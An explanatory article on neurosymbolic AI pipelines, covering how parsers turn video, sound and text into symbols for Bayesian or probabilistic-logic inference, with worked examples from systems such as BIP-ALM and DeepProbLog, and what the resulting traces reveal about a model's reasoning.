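# Neurosymbolic pipelines: parsing images, sound and text into symbols before probabilistic inference, and what this reveals about a model's reasoning

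## What are these systems, and what does it mean to inspect their reasoning?

A neurosymbolic pipeline is an AI system that answers questions in two stages. First, a neural network, which learns from examples, turns raw images, sound or text into explicit statements such as "the apple is in the fridge". A separate procedure then computes the answer from those statements, using rules or probabilities that a person can read. Researchers build systems this way partly to get better answers to questions that take many steps and to need less training data. They also hope to make the reasoning easier to inspect, since anyone can read the statements and see how the answer followed from them.

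It is less clear how much a reader learns that way, because the statements do not show how the network arrived at them or whether its words mean what the reader thinks they mean.

### Parser, symbols, inference layer

The neural part, the parser, outputs symbols, which are named, discrete statements or variables such as red_light or In(apple, fridge). The inference layer computes the answer from these symbols. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the design with a simplified driving task. The parser takes a picture from a dashboard camera and gives a probability for each of three symbols, say 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The inference layer has a single rule, that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and may go otherwise. Because the probability of a red light is high, the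 system will most likely conclude that the car should stop.

The traffic rule is written in terms of lights and pedestrians, not pixels, and its author can state it exactly in one line. A network has to learn which arrangements of pixels amount to a pedestrian, because nobody can write that down by hand.

A single network has no middle stage. It takes in the picture and outputs "stop", with only layers of unlabelled numbers in between. Many large general-purpose models have this form. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for instance, describes one model that takes text, images, audio and video directly and produces video with sound. Such a model can also serve as the parser in a pipeline. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) tests this arrangement on several tasks, leaving the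 reasoning to an ordinary program. One task was to add up five handwritten digits. In one case Google's Gemini read the digits as 8, 0, 3, 7 and 1, but the dataset gave the last one as 2, so the program's total was 19 instead of the official 20. If a single network had produced the 19, a person would have seen only a wrong total. The list of digits shows that the mismatch came from the last digit, which does look more like a 1 in the image.

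*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) explains that in such a design, the vocabulary of the middle stage usually exists before the system runs, while an opaque computation fills in the values during the run. One can know beforehand that a system will report on red lights, but this doesn't explain why it reported one in a particular picture.

### Bayes' rule and an invented burglary

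The traffic rule gives a plain yes or no once the symbols are certain. Other pipelines weigh several explanations of what the parser reports, and the standard way to do so is Bayes' rule. It starts from the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis holds. From these it gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

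P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

In an invented example, a camera and a microphone cover a kitchen at night, and the parser turns their signals into two symbols, window_open and glass_breaking. Suppose the only hypotheses are a burglar, with a prior of 0.1, and the cat, with a prior of 0.9. The chance of both an open window and the sound of breaking glass is 0.8 for the burglar and 0.05 for the cat, which breaks glasses but seldom opens windows. The lower half of the table shows what happens if the parser reports a closed window instead, with likelihoods of 0.1 for the burglar and 0.5 for the cat.

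| Symbols from the parser | Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| window_open, glass_breaking | burglar | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| window_open, glass_breaking | cat | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.36 |
| window_closed, glass_breaking | burglar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| window_closed, glass_breaking | cat | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Initially, the cat was nine times as likely as the burglar. The open window and the breaking glass together are sixteen times as probable with a burglar as with the cat, so the burglar is now more likely.

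The trace, the record of symbols and numbers that led to the answer, shows that the window decided the matter. The glass breaks in both cases, but the posterior probability of a burglar drops from 0.64 to 0.02 when only the window changes. A reader can also dispute the numbers. Someone whose cat does open windows might replace 0.05 with 0.3, which would lower the probability of a burglar to about 0.23. But the trace doesn't show whether the window was actually open. If a reflection on the pane misled the parser, the alarm would be false even though the arithmetic was correct.

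### Where the design came from

The question of what ties a symbol to the world is older than these systems. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols that a program manipulates purely by their shape could mean anything except to the people who read them. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, which defines words only with other Chinese words. Harnad proposed a hybrid system in which a neural network would learn from sensory input to recognise horses and stripes and attach names to them. Other symbols could then get their meaning from these names, so that a person who knew horses and stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse" and "stripes".

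Today's pipelines keep that division of labour but drop a condition Harnad attached to it. He held that the hybrid should have no self-contained symbolic module, because separating symbols from perception would disconnect them from their meanings. An inference layer is very nearly such a module, since the traffic rule runs the same way whatever in the picture triggers red_light. Harnad also held that grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the mind, because a machine that performs well doesn't need symbols with a meaning of their own. That exemption no longer seems to apply once a person reads the symbols to check the machine.

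Two systems from 2018 and 2019 show the pipeline in an early and fairly pure form. Both answered questions about CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, with questions built from 90 templates. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which one network lists the objects in the picture with their shape, size, colour, material and position. Another network turns the question into a short program, and fixed Python code runs the program on the list. Its training included the dataset's correct programs for only 270 questions, and it answered 99.8% of questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. Yi and colleagues claimed "full transparency to the reasoning process", but their comparison with an earlier system is a reason to treat that phrase with caution. The earlier system also wrote a program for each question but ran it with a learned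 network, and it tended to produce long, wrong programs that still led to the correct answer.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for most of the labels. Its system learned colours, shapes and how to parse questions from pictures paired with questions and answers, although its object detector still needed 4,000 images with boxes marked around the objects. Training began with scenes of at most three objects and questions about a single one ("What's the color of the cylinder?"), then moved on to relations between objects and longer questions. The system represents a word such as "cube" as a learned vector, a list of numbers, and calculates the probability that an object is a cube from how close the object's own vector is to it. A program step that filters for green cubes therefore produces one probability per object, which the next step takes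 as its input. After training on 5,000 images, the system classified object properties with about 99% accuracy. It did less well on spatial relations, which no question asked about directly. One can follow the execution step by step and see which objects remain, but the system learned what "cube" means entirely from what helped it answer questions correctly.

The same period produced DeepProbLog, a programming language that passes a network's probabilities to logical rules.

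### Four tests of inspectability

"Transparent" and "interpretable" are imprecise terms. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that interpretability covers several distinct ideas, and that a rule-based model is not automatically interpretable. A person can work through a short list of rules in reasonable time, but an unwieldy list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

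Giving a whole system a single grade has the same problem. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 191 studies by explainability and put 74 in the lowest class, 110 in the next and only 7 above that. They concluded that the gains were "less evident than imagined". However, these counts depend heavily on the grading criteria. One method extracts named features from images and reasons over them with explicit rules, but it is in the lowest class because a neural network produces the features. Few pipelines with a learned parser could do well by that standard, however clear the rest of the system is.

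It is more useful to ask four separate questions about a system, because it may pass some and fail others. Can a person trace the answer to the symbols? Does each symbol stand for what its name suggests? Does all the information that affects the answer pass through the symbols? Can a person use them to find errors or predict the system's behaviour?

Tracing calls for a faithful explanation, one that describes the computation that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons that do not match what the program computed. Pipelines start with an advantage in faithfulness because the steps of the inference layer are themselves the computation. Yang also requires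 that a person can change a symbol by hand and have the change carry through to the answer, as it did with the closed window. However, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced its symbols. They regard these systems as interpretable by design only when the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and the network and the rules attach the same meaning to each symbol.

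That last condition concerns grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing in the input it should stand for. Labels for every light and pedestrian are expensive, so developers usually train on the correct action alone. If the parser reports red_light when the input shows a pedestrian, the system still chooses the correct action. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. They suspect that people overlook the possibility because they are used to ordinary logic programming, where names match meanings from the start.

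A trace may also be well grounded but incomplete. Parsers commonly pass on numbers rather than bare words. If window_open has a value of 0.83 one night and 0.79 another, the difference might reflect how dark it is outside, and an answering stage that is itself a trained network could learn to exploit it. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, networks trained to predict human-named features first and to compute the answer only from them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats leakage as a defect that makes a model harder to interpret and to correct by hand. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that the evidence of harm to interpretability is often inconclusive. On this view, real lists of features are rarely complete, and some leakage is often necessary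 for a model to be accurate and still correctable by people. Even if that is right, a person who reads only the feature names will not know what other information affected the answer.

Researchers seldom test whether people can use the symbols. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts and must have missed some studies, but Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%. The figure is for explainable AI in general, and pipelines may do better or worse. However, one reason Suh and colleagues encountered for skipping the evaluation was that the method was explainable by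 design, and people say the same of pipelines. Testing the kitchen alarm would be fairly simple. Researchers could show one group of householders the full traces of twenty alarms and another group only the verdicts, then count how many false alarms each group catches.

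## How does a system get from video, sound and text to a conclusion?

The kitchen alarm example began with two finished symbols, window_open and glass_breaking, and left out how a system extracts them from video and sound. BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models) is a good system for studying that process because its designers documented every stage. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it to answer questions about what a person in a household video wants and believes. Their paper, *MMToM-QA*, also introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, on which they compared BIP-ALM with people and other models.

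Each question comes with a clip from a simulated apartment and a written description of the rooms and the person's actions. In one example, a woman named Emily walks from the bathroom to the kitchen, passing a table with a wine glass on it. She opens and closes a cabinet, then heads towards another. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The video shows her leaving the wine glass on the table. Only the text mentions a cupcake in the microwave, and it lists none in the cabinets. The cupcake is the better answer, but a system needs both sources to be confident of it.

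### From frames and sentences to predicates

Each video frame consists of a colour image and the distance from the camera to each pixel. The parser also needs a segmentation map, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. It uses these to place every pixel as a point in three-dimensional space and group the points into a voxel map, a grid of small cubes. It then estimates a box around each object from the cubes and uses the boxes to build a scene graph, a diagram whose nodes are the objects and the person and whose edges are the relations between them. BIP-ALM has only two kinds of edge, "inside" and "close". The parser also marks each container as open or closed, based on changes in the size of the container's box.

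In the published experiments, the simulator directly supplied the segmentation maps and the person's body positions. The results therefore don't show how well the system would do if a network had to find the cupcake in the image and sometimes made mistakes.

GPT-4 separates the text description into the state of the apartment, the person's actions and the question. It turns the state into predicates, which name a relation and the things it connects, such as In(apple, fridge), and the actions into short commands such as "walk towards kitchen". Its instructions include a few worked examples, one of which has an error: the sentence puts a man called Mark in the bathroom, but the sample answer puts him in the bedroom. This is probably harmless, since Mark goes straight to the kitchen, but the later stages use only the predicates, so they cannot check them against the original text.

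A fusion step then merges the two streams. It rewrites the scene graphs as predicates in the same form as those from the text, and combines both sets to describe the apartment at the start. It then matches the actions in the text to those in the video and cuts the video into intervals, one per action. At each interval, it updates the state with any new information from the frame. In Emily's case, the video shows that she is close to the microwave, and the text specifies that the cupcake is inside it. The merged record contains both facts and the order of her actions.

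If the video and text contradict each other, BIP-ALM keeps the predicate from the text and deletes the one from the video, on the grounds that vision is more prone to error. The rule suits this benchmark because the descriptions come from the simulator's records. It would work poorly for descriptions people wrote from memory, and Jin and colleagues suggest adjusting it to each source's reliability in a given setting.

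The system parses the question last, turning it into two hypotheses. Each consists of a goal, which is an object, and a belief, which is a predicate or its negation. In Emily's question the two goals differ. In other questions the goal is fixed and the hypotheses differ in the belief, for instance whether a man who wants a salmon thinks there is one in the fridge.

### Running a planner backwards

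To choose between the hypotheses, the system uses Bayesian inverse planning, which infers a person's goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make the observed actions likely. Cognitive scientists had already used the method to reproduce people's judgements in simple settings. It starts from a forward model of how somebody with a given goal would act. A common version appears in the work of Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SIFToM*, on a household robot:

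π(a | s, g) = exp(Q(s, a, g) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′, g) / T)

The left side is the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in situation s. Q scores the action by the best plan that starts with it and reaches the goal, so an action that begins a short, easy plan gets a high score. The denominator sums over all the actions a′ open to the person, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature T sets how consistently people choose well. They nearly always take the best action when T is low and choose more randomly as it rises.

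Bayes' rule turns this around, from actions to goals. BIP-ALM adds beliefs, because people act on where they think things are. Its posterior for a goal g and a present belief bₜ, given all states s and actions a up to step t, is

P(g, bₜ | s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀) × ∏ [π(aᵢ | g, bᵢ) × P(bᵢ | bᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)]

∝ means "proportional to", because the formula omits the division that makes the posteriors add up to 1. P(g) is the prior for the goal, and P(b₀) is the prior for the person's initial belief. ∏ multiplies the bracket over all steps i from 1 to t. The first factor in the bracket is the likelihood of the person's action at step i, given this goal and belief. The second is the probability of belief bᵢ, given the previous belief and what the person could see.

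Since there are only two hypotheses, the system needs only the ratio of their posteriors:

P(H₁ | s, a) / P(H₂ | s, a) = [π(aₜ | g₁, b₁) / π(aₜ | g₂, b₂)] × [P(b₁ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ) / P(b₂ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ)] × ∏ [π(aᵢ | g₁, b̂ᵢ) / π(aᵢ | g₂, b̂ᵢ)]

The first fraction compares how well the two hypotheses explain the latest action. The second compares how plausible the two present beliefs are given everything the person has seen. The product repeats the first comparison for each earlier action. The question specifies only the present belief, so the system estimates the earlier ones, written b̂. It starts by treating every location as equally likely for an object and rules out locations as the person sees them. It then passes on the belief as a list of the remaining possible locations, without their probabilities.

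The ratio includes no prior for the goals, so the system starts by treating cupcakes and wine glasses as equally likely targets. Someone who knew that Emily was laying the table for guests could multiply the ratio by different starting odds.

The table works through Emily's case with invented likelihoods, on the assumption that the belief fraction is 1.

| What Emily does | Likelihood if she wants a cupcake | Likelihood if she wants a wine glass | Ratio |
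|---|---|---|---|
| walks past the wine glass on the table | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| heads on towards the cabinets and the microwave | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| both | 0.20 | 0.03 | 6.7 |

The odds are 6.7 to 1 for the cupcake, a probability of 0.87. Most of the evidence comes from Emily walking past the wine glass without picking it up. If she had missed the glass because she was reading her phone, walking past it would not be evidence about her goal, and the odds would drop to 1.3 to 1. BIP-ALM has no symbol for distraction. It assumes that a person in the simulator sees everything in the room that is not inside a closed container.

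### A network supplies the likelihoods

In the older form of inverse planning, a planning program calculates the likelihood of each action, using a formula like the one for the robot. This becomes slow in a large setting, and the benchmark's apartments average about 16 containers and surfaces and 26 objects. Jin and colleagues replaced the planner with a language model. They give the model a short prompt with the goal, the state of the apartment and where the person thinks the object could be. The system then reads off the probability the model assigns to the action the person took. To improve these estimates, they fine-tuned two fairly small models, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, on 20,000 examples from 1,000 simulated videos. The examples contained states, beliefs, goals and actions, but none of the test's questions.

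The central numbers in the calculation so come from a network. A reader can check that 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.2, but the trace doesn't show why the first number is 0.5. Much of the system's accuracy depends on these numbers. With the same symbols and formula, the LLaMA 2 version answered 59.7% of questions correctly before fine-tuning and 76.7% after. The gain was largest on questions in which somebody opens a container and closes it without taking anything, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 72.0%.

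The real ratios can also be much closer to even than the invented one. In one example, a woman called Karen opens an oven that contains a plate and a cupcake, then closes it again, and BIP-ALM must judge whether she is looking for a salmon or a plate. When she opened the oven, the plate was more likely. After she closed it, the ratio was 1.32 to 1 for the salmon, a probability of about 0.57. In another example, Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open a microwave that has none in it. BIP-ALM gave odds of 1.82 to 1 that she thinks there is one inside, whereas GPT-4 on its own chose the opposite answer. Both of BIP-ALM's answers were correct, and the benchmark gives the same credit for odds of 1.32 to 1 as for odds of 100 to 1.

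For questions about beliefs, the program also takes a sensible shortcut that a reader could not predict from the formula alone. To represent the hypothesis that Elizabeth does not expect a glass in the microwave, it deletes the microwave from her list of possible places and calculates how likely her action would then be. For the opposite hypothesis, it deletes one of the other places instead. If her action is least likely with the microwave deleted, the program concludes that she thinks the glass could be there.

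### The results in 2024

The benchmark has 134 videos and 600 questions. The videos average 1,462 frames and 36 actions. Half the questions are about beliefs and half are about goals, and each has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. For comparison, 180 people answered a sample of 120 questions, some with both sources and some with only one. GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted images.

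| Correct answers (%) | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 76.7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J | 75.3 | 71.7 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 for text only) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |

Both people and BIP-ALM did best with video and text together, and both did worse without the text than without the video. GPT-4V scored below chance because its mistakes were systematic. It was right 94% of the time when a person was about to open a container that held the object, and 13% of the time when the container did not hold it. Jin and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V confused what the person believed with what was true. These results are from 2024, and the general-purpose models in the comparison are several generations old.

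The test also somewhat favored BIP-ALM. A program with access to the simulated person's planner wrote the questions, pairing a hypothesis that fitted the actions with one that did not, and BIP-ALM's language model had been trained on people generated by the same simulator. Some evidence suggests that this advantage does not fully explain BIP-ALM's results. Three volunteers steered the figure through two apartments that were not in the training data, which yielded 120 further questions. The LLaMA 2 version of BIP-ALM answered 77.0% of them correctly, and GPT-4V answered 48.9%. Another video model still scored 47.5% on the main test after fine-tuning on the training videos, although that training taught it to describe scenes and actions, not to predict what a person would do next.

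Jin and colleagues list three kinds of failure. The system cannot fill in facts that the video does not show, such as the contents of a closed cabinet. It reasons only over symbols, so it cannot form an image of the path a person is walking and what lies further along it. And the language model sometimes misestimates how likely an action is. The second failure is hard to see in the scores, since the LLaMA 2 version got 80.0% on the questions written to test it, more than on any other kind of goal question. All the videos show a person looking for an object, and the questions do not cover emotions or preferences.

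### Vocabulary, competing readings and conflict

BIP-ALM reflects three choices that the designer of any parser has to make. The first is which symbols to include. With "inside" and "close", a parser can report a cupcake in the microwave but not a person looking at a box. *Neural-Symbolic VideoQA* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the opposite choice for real videos. Its parser produces subject-relation-object triples, such as "person, looking at, box", and a separate list of actions with start and end times. The times make it possible to answer questions such as whether the person interacts with a box after taking a cup from somewhere. In the paper's example, the person does both things but in the wrong order, so the answer is no. However, each relation in the triples connects the person to an object, so they can't represent a cupcake in a microwave, and no rule in the inference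 layer can recover that information. A larger vocabulary covers more questions but gives the parser more distinctions to get wrong.

A parser can also pass on one reading of the input or several readings with their probabilities. BIP-ALM passes on one, so a predicate is either in the record or absent from it. Designers of spoken dialogue systems, which take requests by voice, had to deal with uncertain readings early because speech recognisers made so many mistakes. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews systems that handle these errors with an explicit Bayesian model of uncertainty. Such a system turns the sound into a probability distribution over dialogue acts, which are symbols for what the speaker is doing, such as requesting a phone number. A further step infers what the user wants from this distribution, as *YARBUS* (2015) describes.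 *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) uses the recogniser's whole list of alternative readings as evidence each time it updates this estimate. *Neural Belief Tracker* (2016) likewise combines the predictions for all the alternatives, then blends the result with the estimate from earlier turns.

Keeping alternative readings matters because context can change which one is most probable. Suppose a recogniser gives "potato" a probability of 0.55 and "tomato" 0.45, but the speaker is making a salad, which makes a request for a tomato nine times as likely as a request for a potato. Combining the recogniser's probabilities with this context gives "tomato" a probability of about 0.88. If the parser had passed on only its most probable reading, "potato", the later inference could not have used the context to favour "tomato".

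The same example suggests another way to handle conflicts between streams. When text and video conflict, BIP-ALM follows the text. This rule is simple and easy to check, but it discards the conflicting video evidence. Bayes' rule instead weights each stream by how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another. This requires a probability from each stream, and a badly calibrated network can assign a high probability to something false.

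### Speech and other sounds

Little published work follows sound all the way through this kind of pipeline, especially sounds other than speech. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) divides its field into audio-to-text reasoning, audio-to-speech reasoning, joint reasoning over audio and video, and reasoning by agents. It describes all four as a model generating an output from its input, with optional reasoning steps in between. Its categories do not include a separate probability model over named sounds.

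The household robot of Ying and colleagues is the most complete example for speech. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribes what a person says, and the language model Llama 3.1 turns the transcript into a goal for the robot and assigns it a probability. If the goal is valid and its probability is high enough, the robot acts on it immediately. Otherwise, the system observes the person's actions, uses inverse planning to infer the goal that the person and robot probably share, and derives the tasks the person might give the robot. It then scores each task by multiplying how well the person's actions fit a shared goal that includes the task by the probability Llama assigns to the task given the transcript.

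In a demonstration, a person put a bowl and milk on the table and asked for the cereal. Because of background noise, Whisper transcribed the request as "Can you pass the CD box?" No CD was in sight. The bowl and milk suggested that the person wanted cereal, or possibly coffee, and Llama rated "CD box" as closer in sound to a cereal box than to coffee, so the robot fetched the cereal. The transcript was never corrected, so the trace would show a wrong sentence, a correct goal and the actions that explain the difference.

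To test the system more widely, Ying and colleagues collected 280 spoken instructions and added versions with noise, foreign accents and mispronounced words, for 3,080 recordings in all. The system picked the right goal in 74% of trials, compared with 80% for people and 64% for Whisper and Llama without the visual context. Google's Gemini Pro, given the speech and a description of the person's actions, reached 70%. In 36 videos of real breakfast preparation, the system was right 83% of the time and people were always right. The system needs a complete list of possible goals in advance. This excludes absurd readings such as the CD, but also any request that the list's author did not foresee.

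*Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the full design for sounds other than speech. The aim was to recognise events made up of several sounds, such as a riot, which might combine shouting, breaking glass and sirens. For each second of audio, a neural network gives a probability for each of ten classes, including siren, dog bark and drilling. Rules written in DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, then calculate the probability of the larger event.

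The experiments used a much simpler event than a riot, in which the same kind of sound had to occur twice within a set number of seconds. Accuracy fell from 87% with a two-second window to 64% with a five-second window. The rule is exact at any length, but a longer window contains more clips that the network can misclassify. Roig Vilamala and colleagues also built the sequences artificially by joining unrelated one-second clips. Their ten sound classes are mutually exclusive, so the system cannot represent a dog barking during a siren.

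Sound can also help identify who did something. *MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets up household mysteries such as "Who turned on the laundry?" with two simulated suspects. One model predicts each suspect's next action from visual evidence, then multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that it would make the sound heard. With vision alone, the model needed 85% of the evidence to reach an accuracy of 0.8, and with sound it needed 80%. In unfamiliar apartments, adding sound reduced the figure only from 92% to 91%. Two human experts needed 48%. The model used sound only to predict the first action in each simulation, which limits how much sound could help. It also did not have to recognise sounds, because a table listed which sound each action makes.

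*SAR-LM* (Taheri, Ma and Benetos, 2025) has the reverse arrangement, with a rich parser for sound and no separate probability model. It converts recordings into transcripts, emotion labels, names of sounds with their times, musical notes and chords, and leaves the reasoning to a language model. On 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73.5% correctly from these symbols and 78.6% from the raw audio. One failure concerned the order of four sounds: a light switch, boiling water, a doorbell and a ticking clock. The list of symbols showed that the model failed because the sound detector had missed the light switch and the water. A model that wrote its description directly from the recording got the order right.

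## How does uncertainty about the symbols reach the answer?

In the salad example, keeping both "potato" and "tomato" as possible readings made it possible to choose between them using later evidence. Probabilistic neurosymbolic predictors do the same in pipelines that reason with logical rules. The parser gives a probability for each value a symbol could have, and the inference layer works out what the rules imply for each combination of values. The founding example is DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), the language used in the experiments on repeated sounds. It extends ProbLog, in which a programmer attaches probabilities to facts and writes ordinary logical rules about them, by letting a neural network supply the probabilities.

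### Adding up the combinations

One of their test tasks is to add two handwritten digits. The network gives ten probabilities for each image, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The program has a single rule, that the answer is the sum of the two digits. The probability of an answer y for an input x is then

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x),

where the sum runs over every combination c for which the rules give y. A combination assigns one value to each symbol, in this case one digit to each image. To get P(c | x), most systems multiply the probabilities of the individual values.

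Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.8 probability of being a 1 and a 0.2 probability of being a 2. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7.

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 4 |

Two combinations give a sum of 3, so its probability is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Someone inspecting this answer would see that 1 + 2 contributes about 90% of that probability, and could check whether the two images show a 1 and a 2.

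The trace is harder to summarise when the network is less sure. If the probabilities of 1 and 2 were 0.6 and 0.4 for the first image and 0.55 and 0.45 for the second, the most probable reading would be 1 and 1, at 0.33. But the most probable sum would still be 3, at 0.49, because 1 + 2 (0.27) and 2 + 1 (0.22) both lead to it. Showing only the most probable reading would contradict the answer, and showing only 1 + 2 would leave out nearly half of the answer's probability.

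An inspector can also ask how much the answer depends on each symbol. Manhaeve and colleagues describe a game in which the player flips two coins and draws a ball, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The network gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2, and half the balls are red, so the probability of winning is 0.96. DeepProbLog also calculates how fast this probability changes with each input, because training requires it. The rate is 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second, so checking the first coin is more useful. If the first coin shows tails, the probability of winning falls to 0.6, whereas tails on the second would lower it only to 0.95.

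These rates also make it possible to train the network without labels for the symbols. In the addition task, Manhaeve and colleagues gave it only pairs of images and their sums. Training uses each error in the sum to correct the digit probabilities, although a wrong reading of the digits can sometimes fit all the sums too. Once the network has learned to read digits, the same program can add longer numbers without further training.

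### Why the sum is hard to compute

The example has four combinations, but the number grows quickly. Two four-digit numbers make eight images, with 100 million combinations of digits, and two 15-digit numbers have 10³⁰. The general problem, weighted model counting, is to add up the probabilities of all the assignments that make a logical formula true, given a probability for each of its variables. It is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) points out that even approximating the result with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding one solution to any such puzzle.

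DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit, a diagram of additions and multiplications that calculates shared parts only once. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a burglar alarm. A burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either sets off the alarm. Mary hears the alarm with a probability of 0.5 and calls if she hears it. To find the probability of a call, the program first collects the relevant facts and rules. It then rewrites them as a single formula, which is true if Mary hears the alarm and there is a burglary or an earthquake. It compiles this formula into a circuit and evaluates it from the bottom up, adding at each "or" and multiplying at each "and". To avoid double-counting cases where both events happen, the "or" can combine a burglary (0.1) with an earthquake but no burglary (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). The total is 0.28, and multiplying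 it by 0.5 gives 0.14.

A person can check every number in this circuit. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but Marra and colleagues note that in the worst case the size grows exponentially with the formula. A very large circuit still gives the exact answer, but nobody could read it. Even a list of all the combinations behind one answer soon becomes too long. For example, there are 5,001 ways to add two whole numbers to get 5,000, if 0 is allowed and order matters. A reader will see only the few most probable combinations, and needs to know what share of the total probability they cover.

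How hard the calculation is depends heavily on the structure of the rules. A person adding long numbers works column by column and only has to remember the carry. Belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities between linked variables, can exploit this kind of structure and gives exact results for addition. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) used it to add 100-digit numbers, which have far too many possible combinations of digits to list. But only about one sum in ten was correct, because the parser's mistakes add up, as they did over the longer sound windows. A parser that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time will read all 200 digits of two 100-digit numbers correctly only 13% of the time.

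### What approximate methods leave to read

The simplest way to shorten the calculation is to keep only the most probable combinations. Scallop, another language for such pipelines, can keep only the k most probable ways of reaching an answer. With k set to 1, the first digit example would give 0.56 for a sum of 3 instead of 0.62. A reader can follow that calculation completely, but the trace doesn't show how much probability was left out.

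*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with no values assigned and fixes one symbol at a time. After each step, a procedure checks whether every way of filling in the remaining symbols would give the target answer, whether none would, or whether this is still undecided. The method searches further only in the third case. For example, when it checks whether a grid of digits is a valid Sudoku, two identical digits in the same row rule out every grid that contains them, whatever the other cells hold.

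The method gives the exact probability if the search runs to the end, and a lower and an upper bound if it stops early. The lower bound is the total probability of the combinations the search has confirmed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those it has ruled out. Suppose the search for a sum of 3 has covered only the cases where the first digit is 1. It has confirmed 1 + 2, with a probability of 0.56, and ruled out 1 + 1, with a probability of 0.24, so the true value lies between 0.56 and 0.76. The most probable sum must be 3, since no other sum can have a probability above 0.44.

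Valentin and colleagues compared several methods for adding two N-digit numbers, giving each a similar, fairly short training budget. DeepProbLog finished within the time limit only for two-digit numbers. For four-digit numbers, the exact version of DPNL got 83.2% of sums right and took 6.1 seconds of reasoning per training example. A version that stops reasoning after a set time got 82.7% right and took 0.27 seconds. For eight-digit numbers, only the time-limited version finished, averaging 72% accuracy, but its results varied widely between runs.

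The bounds are always valid, but they can be too wide to be useful. On 4 × 4 Sudoku grids, which the system had to classify as valid or invalid, accuracy was 53% with a limit of 0.06 seconds per example, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing, and 88% with 0.08 seconds. The bounds cover only errors in the calculation, not errors in the parser's reading of the digits.

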